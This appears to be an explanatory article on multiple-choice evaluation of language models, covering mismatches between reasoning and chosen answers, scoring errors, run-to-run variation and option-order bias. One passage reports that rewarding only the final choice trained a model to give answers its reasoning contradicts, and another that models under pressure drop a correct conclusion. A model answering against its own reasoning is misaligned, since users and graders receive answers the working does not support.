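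GPT-3.5's reasoning was about equally good in both multiple-choice columns, but its choices collapsed when "Something else" was always correct. It reasoned correctly on 80 per cent of the 300 problems, which is 240, and chose correctly on 16.67 per cent, which is 50. Even if all 50 correct choices followed sound reasoning, they would account for only 50 of the 240 soundly reasoned responses. The rest must have ended in a wrong choice:

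240 − 50 = 190

This is a lower bound because some of the 50 correct choices may have followed faulty reasoning. Each one that did would mean one more case of sound reasoning ending in a wrong choice, so the true figure lies between 190 and 240. The same subtraction gives at least 173 such cases for Llama 3 8B, 156 for Gemma and 110 for Llama 3.2 1B.

GPT-4o had no such collapse. It chose correctly more often than it reasoned correctly, so at least 15 of its correct choices followed a mistake. This can easily happen when the correct answer is not listed, because a miscalculated result will usually be missing too and also lead to "Something else". This helped GPT-4o far more on the deduction problems, where it correctly chose "Something else" 83.67 per cent of the time with a reasoning accuracy of 41.81 per cent.

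### Right choices after faulty reasoning

The true/false questions produced the opposite mismatch on a larger scale. When the correct answer was "True", Gemma chose correctly on 295 arithmetic items (98.33 per cent) but reasoned correctly on only 171 (57 per cent), so at least 124 correct choices came with faulty reasoning.

Gemma's results when the correct answer was "False" explain why. It chose correctly on just 10 per cent of those items, so it must have been answering "True" to almost everything. Its selection accuracy averaged over the two sets was about 54 per cent, little better than chance. The same bias also produced the opposite mismatch, in which sound reasoning led to a wrong choice. Gemma reasoned correctly on 137 of the "False" items but chose correctly on 30, so this happened on at least 107 items.

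Gemma would have scored higher than GPT-4o on a test with only true statements. Mixing true and false statements exposes the habit, but it still doesn't show which correct answers the model worked out.

### Where the choice comes apart from the reasoning

Song and colleagues also sorted the faulty responses of GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama 3 8B by what went wrong. The percentages below are shares of each model's faulty responses, not of all its responses.

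Some errors occur when a model matches its result to an option. It might correctly work out the coat's price as 5,400 pence, then choose the wrong option when converting to pounds. Unit and decimal errors like this accounted for about 9 per cent of Llama 3 8B's faulty responses to five-option questions. Matching also seems to get harder as the list grows. When arithmetic questions had eleven options instead of five, with the right value always listed, GPT-3.5's selection accuracy fell from 83.67 to 71.67 per cent, while its reasoning accuracy fell by less than two points. Gemma's selection accuracy fell by over 21 points and its reasoning accuracy by 5. GPT-4o was unaffected. The longer lists also contained more values close to the answer, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

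A more common error was to pick the nearest number. For example, a model might correctly work out £54, not find it in the list, and choose £51.30 instead of "Something else". In other responses, the model recalculated repeatedly to try to match one of the listed numbers. Failing to choose "Something else" in these ways accounted for about 29 per cent of Gemma's faulty responses to five-option questions and 14 per cent of Llama 3 8B's. The models may have misapplied a tactic that makes sense in most exams, where one of the listed values is right and a small discrepancy suggests a rounding error. Picking the nearest number occasionally led to the correct option after a slightly wrong calculation, but such cases made up only about 1 per cent of Gemma's faulty responses.

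The wording of the last option also mattered. Replacing "Something else" with "None of the above" nearly doubled GPT-3.5's selection accuracy when that option was always correct, from 16.67 to 32.33 per cent. "None of the above" is the usual phrase in exams, so it had probably appeared as an answer more often in the model's training data. But unfamiliar wording explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because two thirds of the model's choices were still wrong, and with eleven options the change made almost no difference (11.33 against 12 per cent).

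The models also tended to write "True" or "False" before solving the problem, so the working that followed could not change the choice. To counter this, the researchers added an instruction to solve the question before choosing. Gemma's selection accuracy on arithmetic then fell from 98.33 to 77.67 per cent when "True" was correct but rose from 10 to 65 per cent when "False" was correct, which raised the average from 54 to 71 per cent. The instruction also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to wording. When the correct answer was affirmative, asking for "Yes or No" instead of "True or False" cut its accuracy from 75.67 to 49 per cent without the instruction, but only from 80.33 to 80 per cent with it.

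Logic problems give further evidence that early answers are often guesses. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) defined logical operators with made-up names and asked models to apply them in sequence. One operator, TARN, gives "True" only when both inputs are false. When the prompt asked for just the answer to two-step problems, GPT-4o usually gave only that and was right 33 per cent of the time. When the prompt asked for the steps first, it was right on all 30 problems. GPT-4o could evidently solve the problems but didn't unless it wrote out the steps.

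In the remaining mismatches, the model, usually GPT-4o, completed the reasoning correctly but did not name an option. Whether to count these responses as wrong is partly a scoring decision. Song and colleagues required the option's letter, except when the answer was "Something else", so a response that ended at £54 without a letter would have counted as wrong. Their program could also have missed a response that said the answer was not listed but never used the words "Something else". Such misses may have lowered GPT-3.5's score somewhat, but they cannot explain the responses that picked the nearest number.

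### When the mistake is in the scoring

A scoring program can extract the wrong option from a model's response. If it searches for the first phrase such as "the correct answer is A", it will record A even when the model wrote that phrase while considering A, then rejected A and settled on B. The model then appears to have reasoned its way to B but chosen A.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automatic scoring goes wrong. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to questions from a corrected subset of MMLU. They recorded the option the model chose in each response, or "no valid answer" if the model contradicted itself, refused or ran out of space. The researchers compared these records with the results of three automatic methods: a set of 18 text patterns, the most probable first letter, and xFinder,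 a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Method | No format required | Reasoning first | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| First-letter probability | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
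| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

Text patterns and xFinder both did worst when the model reasoned before answering, which is the setting where researchers look for mismatches. The human readers still agreed almost perfectly, so most responses were clear enough to a person.

xFinder mainly went wrong by overlooking real contradictions. In one response, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such responses as having no valid answer, while xFinder recorded a letter. Molfese and colleagues then built a harder test by having another model change the final answers of 1,000 responses so that they contradicted the reasoning. The larger version of xFinder flagged 1.9 per cent of them, and the smaller version 0.6 per cent.

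xFinder could also answer the question itself. When the researchers gave it deliberately ambiguous responses that settled on no option, the larger version sometimes supplied a letter anyway, and the letter was often correct. On one such prompt, it named an option for 59 per cent of the MMLU questions, and 68 per cent of those options were right. A model that reached no conclusion could therefore receive credit for what the scoring model knew.

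A short limit on response length can also make a model appear to fail problems it can solve. Rao and colleagues at first limited responses to 256 tokens, and GPT-4o appeared to solve only 44 per cent of a group of five-step problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved all of them. Longer limits make missing answers less common but do not eliminate them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model gave a usable option in 92.87 per cent of its responses to GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy was 35.9 per cent if the unusable responses are counted as wrong, and 38.6 per cent if they are left out.

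### When the first letter and the written answer differ

Scoring by the most probable first letter also creates mismatches. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often that letter differed from the written answer on MMLU when models were instructed to give only a single letter.

| Model | Questions on which the two choices differed | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first letter |
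|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two sets of answers can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Mixtral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, but its first-letter choice and written answer differed on 9 per cent of the questions. On some of these questions only the first letter was right, and on others only the written answer was, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the scores. Pairing Mixtral's first-letter choices with its written explanations would produce contradictions that no user would have seen.

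Refusals explain some of the disagreements. Llama 2 7B refused in writing to answer any of MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, but a program that picks the most probable first letter still records an answer. The prompt can also bias which letter is most probable. On opinion survey questions, the prompt for Llama 2 70B included an example of the answer format that happened to end in "Answer: C". The most probable first letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

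### When a model declines to choose

More recent models sometimes reason at length without choosing an option. In *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They distinguished wrong choices from responses that reached no conclusion and from blank responses.

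| Model | Correct | Wrong choice | No conclusion | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 16.4% | 0% |

GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 14 of the 73 questions, and GPT-5.4 on only one. The researchers used "no conclusion" for responses that identified missing information, most often an image the model could not interpret or a result from an earlier question. Some of the questions could not be answered as asked, so GPT-5's higher count does not necessarily reflect a fault that OpenAI later corrected. The researchers gave the models each question separately, and seven questions in one exam relied on earlier results that were not repeated. Another 24 of the multiple-choice questions depended on an image.

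Declining to choose may have been the best response to questions with missing results. At least four of the seven such questions must have been multiple-choice, because that exam had only three of any other kind. GPT-5.4 declined once, so it chose an option on at least three questions without the information it needed. When GPT-5 chose an option, it was also correct more often, on 49 of 56 questions (88 per cent) compared with 54 of 72 (75 per cent) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is ahead on accuracy alone because that measure gives no credit for declining. These results don't show that GPT-5 had solved the 14 questions and failed to select the matching option, which was the mismatch found in GPT-4o's unfinished responses.

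### Mismatches in newer models

The logic problems of Rao and colleagues provide the clearest newer examples of correct reasoning with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 seven-step problems. In all 31, it carried out each step correctly and reached "True", but answered "False". When the researchers showed the same reasoning to Claude in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced, it gave the right value every time.

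The error rate was much the same at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, so random sampling alone doesn't explain the errors. Claude made 34 errors of the same kind on a second set of 300 seven-step problems. It made none when the prompt required it to look up and state the result of each step in a set format. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude falls back on "False" when a chain becomes long, but this doesn't explain why its accuracy recovered at eight steps. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini made almost no errors on problems of six to ten steps, so the failure seems specific to a model and a kind of problem. Because the answers were true or false, errors in matching a value to a letter could not occur.

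In reasoning models, the thinking text can remain correct after the answer text has changed to a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies models under pressure to change their answers. In Qwen3-32B, the thinking text was still correct in about half the cases in which the answer first changed to a wrong one. With thinking switched off, the figure fell to 12.8 and 14.6 per cent on two sets of questions, although the model changed its answer more often. Thinking thus made the answers more stable, but it also allowed a correct conclusion to remain in the thinking text without reaching the user. With thinking on, the figure was lower for GSM8K arithmetic, at 32 per cent. The last step of the calculation there produces the answer, which leaves less opportunity for the thinking and the answer to differ.

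Training can make mismatches between reasoning and choice more common. If reinforcement learning rewards only the final choice, a response with the right letter gets full reward even if its reasoning supports another option. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARity*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on questions from Chinese legal exams, where more than one option can be correct. The share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the choice rose from 7 to 31 per cent, as judged by another language model. Some responses rejected every option and then chose one. Others approved several options but selected only some, or argued for one and selected another.

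After training, the reasoning and the choice conflicted in 42 per cent of the wrong answers and 23 per cent of the correct ones. A conflict is therefore a useful warning of an error, but a grader who checked only the choice would have marked 285 contradictory responses as correct. Under the same test, GPT-4o's reasoning and choice conflicted in only 3.4 per cent of its responses to the legal questions and 0.8 per cent of those to the medical questions, so the multiple-choice format does not inevitably produce a high rate.

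*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found a similar increase in a version of Qwen2.5 that can read images. Rewarding only the final answer raised the mismatch rate from 5.88 to 20.40 per cent on multiple-choice questions and from 1.76 to 14.71 per cent on open-ended ones. In a typical multiple-choice mismatch, the model reasoned to one answer and then gave a different letter or guessed at the nearest option, much as the models of 2024 had done. Some of these mismatches may be false alarms, because the model that judged the responses had no access to the images. When the options appeared only in an image, it sometimes reported a contradiction because it couldn't match the letter to an answer.

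## Why does the same question get different answers when it is asked again?

A chatbot that is asked the same question in a new conversation may choose a different option and defend it just as firmly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses "test-retest reliability", a term from psychological testing, for agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and measures the effect of irrelevant changes to the prompt separately. When the prompt is identical, including the order of the options, a change in the answer must come from how the software produces it.

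### How often two runs agree

The answers usually differ because of sampling, the random choice of tokens that chat services normally use. One response to the coat question might begin "25 per cent off £80" and another "The total discount is", and the two are then likely to reach different prices.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a run ends in option i. Two independent runs both choose that option with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the probability that they agree on some option is

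P(agree) = Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, £54, in 60 per cent of runs, £52 in 30 per cent and £56 in 10 per cent. The probability that two runs agree is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so they disagree more often than they agree, even though most runs are correct. Five runs would all agree only about 8 per cent of the time.

On some questions, a model does not consistently favour any one answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4 switching between A and B on almost every sample of a question about being disconnected. The paper uses this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it is an extreme case.

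### Why answers can vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but small differences in arithmetic can still change which token is most probable. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, then adds that to 1.00, the total rounds to 1.01.

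Services that run language models process requests from many users together in batches. The chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how much work they are doing at once. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can give the same result every time for a given batch but a slightly different result when the request is in another batch. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who concluded that changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, are the primary reason nearly all such services give varying results. A user who sends the same prompt at a busy time and a quiet time may therefore get different text, and neither response could include the reason.

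These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, gave a very small Qwen model the same passages alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 per cent). At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other. When the researchers ran the passages alone a second time, nothing changed.

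Even a rate of 0.19 per cent can matter, because one changed token can change everything after it. If each token independently had that chance of changing, a 300-token explanation would have about a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one change.

Longer reasoning gives these differences more chances to change the answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models without sampling under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on the AIME, a mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about one point. When the researchers used a more precise number format, the variation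 on the AIME disappeared.

Most changes in a response's wording don't change its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three models 1,000 school arithmetic problems at temperature zero, with and without a common shortcut that reuses stored calculations when prompts begin with the same text. The shortcut changed the text of 34 to 47 per cent of responses, depending on the model, but only 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. A similar number went from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed.

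Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be fully repeatable. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times through 13 systems. Each system chose the same option every time on between 92.3 and 100 per cent of the questions, and four systems also gave each option the same probability in every run. Providers can choose to offer this repeatability. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang serving software that keeps the calculations the same regardless of batch size. Such methods are slower, by about a factor of two according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

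### How a stable score hides changing answers

Most benchmark reports give a model's score, which can stay almost constant while many of its answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same 335 questions five times over three months. It got between 201 and 208 right each time, or 60 to 62 per cent. The researchers collected the responses between August and December 2023, so the models are older than the publication date suggests.

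GPT-3.5 changed 81 of its answers, or 24 per cent, between the third and fourth attempts, but its score fell only from 205 to 202. Twenty answers went from wrong to right, 23 went from right to wrong, and 38 moved from one wrong option to another. The changes between wrong options could not affect the score, and the other changes nearly cancelled out.

The paper reports that 21 to 33 per cent of responses changed from one attempt to the next. The 33 per cent is probably a misprint, because the changes listed between the last two attempts add up to 81 responses, or 24 per cent. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in all five attempts to 203 of the 335 questions (61 per cent), and GPT-4 to 265 (79 per cent). OpenAI may have updated the models during the three months of testing, so sampling may not explain every change.

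Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, avoided that problem by using models with published weights, which do not change. They ran each model ten times on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and recorded the letter it gave before any explanation. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of the ten scores | Questions answered consistently |
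|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 0.2 points | 74% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.3 points | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 0.1 points | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
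| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

DeepSeek LLM 7B's scores barely changed between runs at a temperature of 1, although it answered only a third of the questions consistently. The larger models were much more consistent at every temperature, but Qwen2.5 72B still answered about one question in eight inconsistently at a temperature of 1.

A small spread in scores is weak evidence of stable answers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) calls Gemini 3 Flash highly stable based on the spread of its scores over five runs. The model may well be stable, but showing this would require comparing its answers to each question across runs.

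### Arguments for and against the same option

Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski (2026), in *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, examined what happens to a model's arguments when its answer changes and its explanation has to change too. They took 200 questions on ethics, law and communication from exam-preparation services, 130 written for medical students and 70 for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. They put each question to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in three fresh sessions with identical wording, and ran more sessions if no answer had a majority.

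GPT-4o changed its answer on 30 questions (15 per cent) and Claude on 19 (about 10 per cent). Claude was much more accurate, with 180 correct answers to GPT-4o's 140, but the difference in how often they changed their answers could be due to chance. On one question, GPT-4o gave three different answers, and it took seven sessions to get a majority.

These counts probably understate how many answers could change. If a model chooses one option 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, three sessions will all agree 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also discarded any GPT-4o response that chose two options and repeated the session until the model chose one.

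Desai and colleagues report that the explanations often contradicted each other, using the same reasoning for an option in one session and against it in another. One question asked which relationship between surgeons and companies was the most ethical. In one session, Claude approved of a company paying for a surgeon and spouse to attend a university course because the purpose was educational, and rejected an expensive restaurant dinner with a product presentation as excessive hospitality. In another, it rejected the course because paying for the spouse was a personal benefit, and approved of the dinner as modest and educational. Claude applied the same standard both times, that a benefit should be educational and not excessive, but reached opposite conclusions.

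Not all the published examples fit this description. When asked how long patients speak before a doctor interrupts, GPT-4o answered about 60 seconds in one session and 23 in another, so the stated facts changed but the reasoning did not. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same two patterns when they reversed the order of names in a question, whereas the prompts in the examples here were identical.

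The procedure may also have produced some of the contradictions. When GPT-4o chose a wrong option without giving reasons, the researchers asked it why the correct option was incorrect, and the experiment by Yim and colleagues showed that models readily supply reasons for an error they are told exists. This follow-up question cannot explain the dinner example, because each response there stated its own choice and compared the two options.

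Each of Claude's explanations could still be faithful to the run that produced it. But someone who read only one of them could not know that the standard it cited had not determined the answer, or that Claude would argue the opposite in another session.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a question can show whether an error is random or systematic. An error is random if the model usually answers correctly but sometimes doesn't, as when it gives the correct answer of £54 in 60 per cent of runs and £52 in 30 per cent. It is systematic if the model gives the same wrong answer in most runs. The two kinds differ in degree, since a model can give a wrong answer in 55 per cent of runs or in all of them.

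As models improve, a larger share of their errors seems to be systematic. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues at a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a consistent wrong answer to 7 per cent of the questions and was inconsistent and mostly wrong on another 29 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 16 and 4 per cent. The larger model made far fewer errors, but a user would have discovered a smaller share of them by repeating the question.

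*Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking…* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ten years of questions from a Chinese qualifying exam for medical laboratory staff. Each model answered every question in three new conversations at least 24 hours apart. The counts for the four exam papers add up to 3,909 questions, but the article gives the total as 3,879.

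| | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong all three times | 328 | 220 |
| Wrong twice | 113 | 82 |
| Wrong once | 149 | 90 |
| Wrong at least once | 590 | 392 |

Of the questions that each model got wrong at least once, it got about 56 per cent wrong all three times. These questions account for a larger share of the wrong answers, about 72 per cent, because each contributes three. If ChatGPT's errors had fallen at random across all the questions, it would have got only about six questions wrong every time, instead of 328.

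The results do not show whether the model chose the same wrong option each time. A model can also get a question wrong three times by chance. If it has an 80 per cent chance of missing the question on each attempt, it will miss all three about half the time. The exam questions were publicly available, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could have made their answers more stable than on new questions. ChatGPT still switched between right and wrong answers on 262 questions, and DeepSeek did so on 172.

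Consistency is still a useful sign that an answer may be right. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, found that consistent answers were more often correct. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten trials to about a quarter of the questions they got wrong.

### What a majority vote can correct

Asking the question several times and taking the most common answer can reduce random errors. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. It works when the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any other, because each wrong answer then tends to get fewer votes.

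Take a question with two options and let p be the probability that one run is correct. With five independent runs, the majority is correct if at least three of them are:

P(majority correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five independent answers each have a 0.6 probability of being correct, the probability that most of them are correct is 0.683, so majority voting helps. If each has a 0.4 probability, the result is 0.317, so voting makes a correct answer less likely. More votes strengthen both effects. With 101 votes, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02.

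On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would leave the expected score at 50 per cent, because losses on questions the model usually gets wrong would cancel gains on those it usually gets right. With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. For example, an option with a probability of 0.4 will usually beat three others with 0.2 each.

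In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested majority voting on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eight reasoning models each answered 1,037 five-option questions from past tests five times, and Ku compared the majority answer with the first answer. The table shows six of the models, including two small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

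| Model | First answer correct | Majority correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | All five answers the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 | 44.6% |
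| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 | 35.3% |

Voting corrected 18 of the about 28 questions that GPT-5 got wrong on its first answer, so most of those errors were random. For DeepSeek-R1, it corrected only 9 of about 30, which better fits Ku's conclusion that the leading models' errors are deterministic and that voting can do little about them. The gains were small as a share of all questions, but a model that is already right 97 per cent of the time can improve by at most three percentage points.

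GPT-5's gain from voting may be partly because the single run used for comparison scored low by chance. In three other single runs on the same questions, with differently worded prompts, it scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent. With voting, it scored 99.0 per cent, at most 0.4 points higher than in those runs, using five times the computation.

The small models gained more correct answers, but they also lost many. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gained 98 and lost 58, as one would expect from a model that tends to choose the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others.

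Voting also complicates the explanation a user sees. The final answer depends on how many runs produced each option, but an explanation taken from one winning run contains only that run's argument. The user would not learn from it that two of the five runs had produced a different answer.

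## Why does reordering the options change the answer?

Reordering a question's options does not change the correct answer, but it can change the option a model chooses. This happens even when the software always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the reordered question is a different prompt and the network computes different probabilities for it. Researchers call the cause option-order bias, a preference for an option because of its position or letter rather than its content.

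### A preference for a letter or for a position

In the coat question, £52 is both option A and the first option. Rotating the options moves the last one to the top and the others down a place, so the list becomes £60, £52, £54, £56. A model that answers A both times has switched from £52 to £60, so something other than the price is affecting its choice. The rotation cannot show whether the model favours the letter A or the first line, because A still labels the first line.

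Changing the labels separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. If the options are labelled C, A, D, B from top to bottom, a model that favours the letter A will lean towards the second option, and a model that favours the first position will lean towards the option labelled C. If the tester removes the labels and asks for the text of an option, only the preference for position, of the two, can remain.

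The early paper *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reported accuracy gaps of about 13 to 85 per cent across orderings. Its experiments did not vary the labels, so they could not distinguish a preference for position from a preference for a letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguished the two in 20 models of that period.

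In the first experiment, every correct answer in MMLU was moved to the same letter. Llama 30B's score rose from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent when the correct answers were all at A, and fell to 41.2 per cent when they were all at D. GPT-3.5's score fell from 67.2 to 65.3 per cent with the answers at A, which put it below Llama 30B.

Zheng and colleagues then shuffled or removed the option labels. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the model giving some letter tokens a higher probability, whatever option they label.

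Without labels, the position of the options still affected the answers of some models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. Removing the labels also changed how the researchers scored models with published weights, because they had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts. This usually lowered accuracy and may account for some of the difference between results with and without labels.

The origin of these preferences is unclear. Some letters may be the correct answer more often in the training text, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the preferences of models of different sizes trained on the same data.

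### A question with four different answers

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example of a question that a model gets right only when the correct option is at A. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which type of energy a radiator gives off, and put the options in four orders. The model answered A every time, which was wrong in three of the four orders.

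| A | B | C | D | Option chosen | Probability of A | Probability of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | heat | – | – |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

No single mistaken belief about radiators would lead to all three wrong answers. In each order that produced a wrong answer, the model split nearly all the probability between A and the correct option. It gave "electrical" almost no probability unless it was option A, so it distinguished heat from the other kinds of energy, but its preference for A outweighed this. A benchmark that used only the first order would have recorded a correct answer.

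### Two factors in one bias score

A question flips if the model chooses different content in at least one rotation. The radiator question flips even though the model picks the same letter every time. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Many bias scores instead measure how unevenly a model's answers fall across the letters. Such a score can be misleading on a benchmark in its original order, because the correct answers may also be uneven. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models place correct answers unevenly in questions they write themselves, too. Asking every question in all its rotations removes any unevenness in the correct answers, because each option then appears once at each letter.

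Ok and colleagues show that one such score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is then the product of two factors:

bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only from questions where the model's answer flips. The other questions can't make the shares uneven, because a model that keeps choosing £54 gives each letter once as £54 moves through the list.

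The same score can therefore describe very different behaviour, as two invented models show:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Share of A among answers to flipping questions | 40% | 85% |
| Share of each other letter among those answers | 20% | 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.346 |
| Share of A among all answers | 31% | 31% |
| Bias score | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Reordering changes X's answers four times as often as Y's, but Y leans much more heavily towards A when its answers do change.

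Across 41 models with published weights and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time over four rotations can therefore flip on at most 20 per cent of the questions. However, the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. Flips were most common where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, which suggests that order matters most when a model is uncertain. The skew mainly reflected the model's preference for particular letters.

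Four options can appear in 24 orders, of which the rotations cover only four. Testing eight of the models on all 24 raised the average flip rate from 37.7 to 47.2 per cent. A model that passes the rotation test may still change its answer when the options appear in another order.

### Averaging over rotations

One correction is to ask the question in every rotation and average the probabilities for each option's content. For n options, the average is

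P(option) = (1/n) × Σ P(letter that holds the option in that rotation)

Each option appears once at each letter, so a preference for A helps every option once. In the radiator example, heat's probabilities in the three orders the model answered wrongly add up to 0.44 + 0.44 + 0.32 = 1.20, while no other option's total is more than about 0.68. Heat was also the most probable option in the first order, so it has the highest average across all four. Counting the four answers as votes would have produced a tie, because the model chose each kind of energy once.

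Averaging over different option orders takes four runs for a four-option question, or 24 if the tester uses every order. Like majority voting, it can't correct a consistent mistake about the content.

A version that takes less computation presents the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels out, because every option gets one favoured and one unfavoured position. But a preference for A and D over B and C remains, because an option that moves from A to D is favoured both times.

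### Dividing out the preference for each letter

Zheng and colleagues designed a second correction, PriDe, to avoid asking every question several times. It assumes that a letter's probability depends only on the model's prior bias toward that letter and the probability the model assigns to the content of the option it labels.

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The procedure has four steps:

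1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5 per cent, in every rotation.
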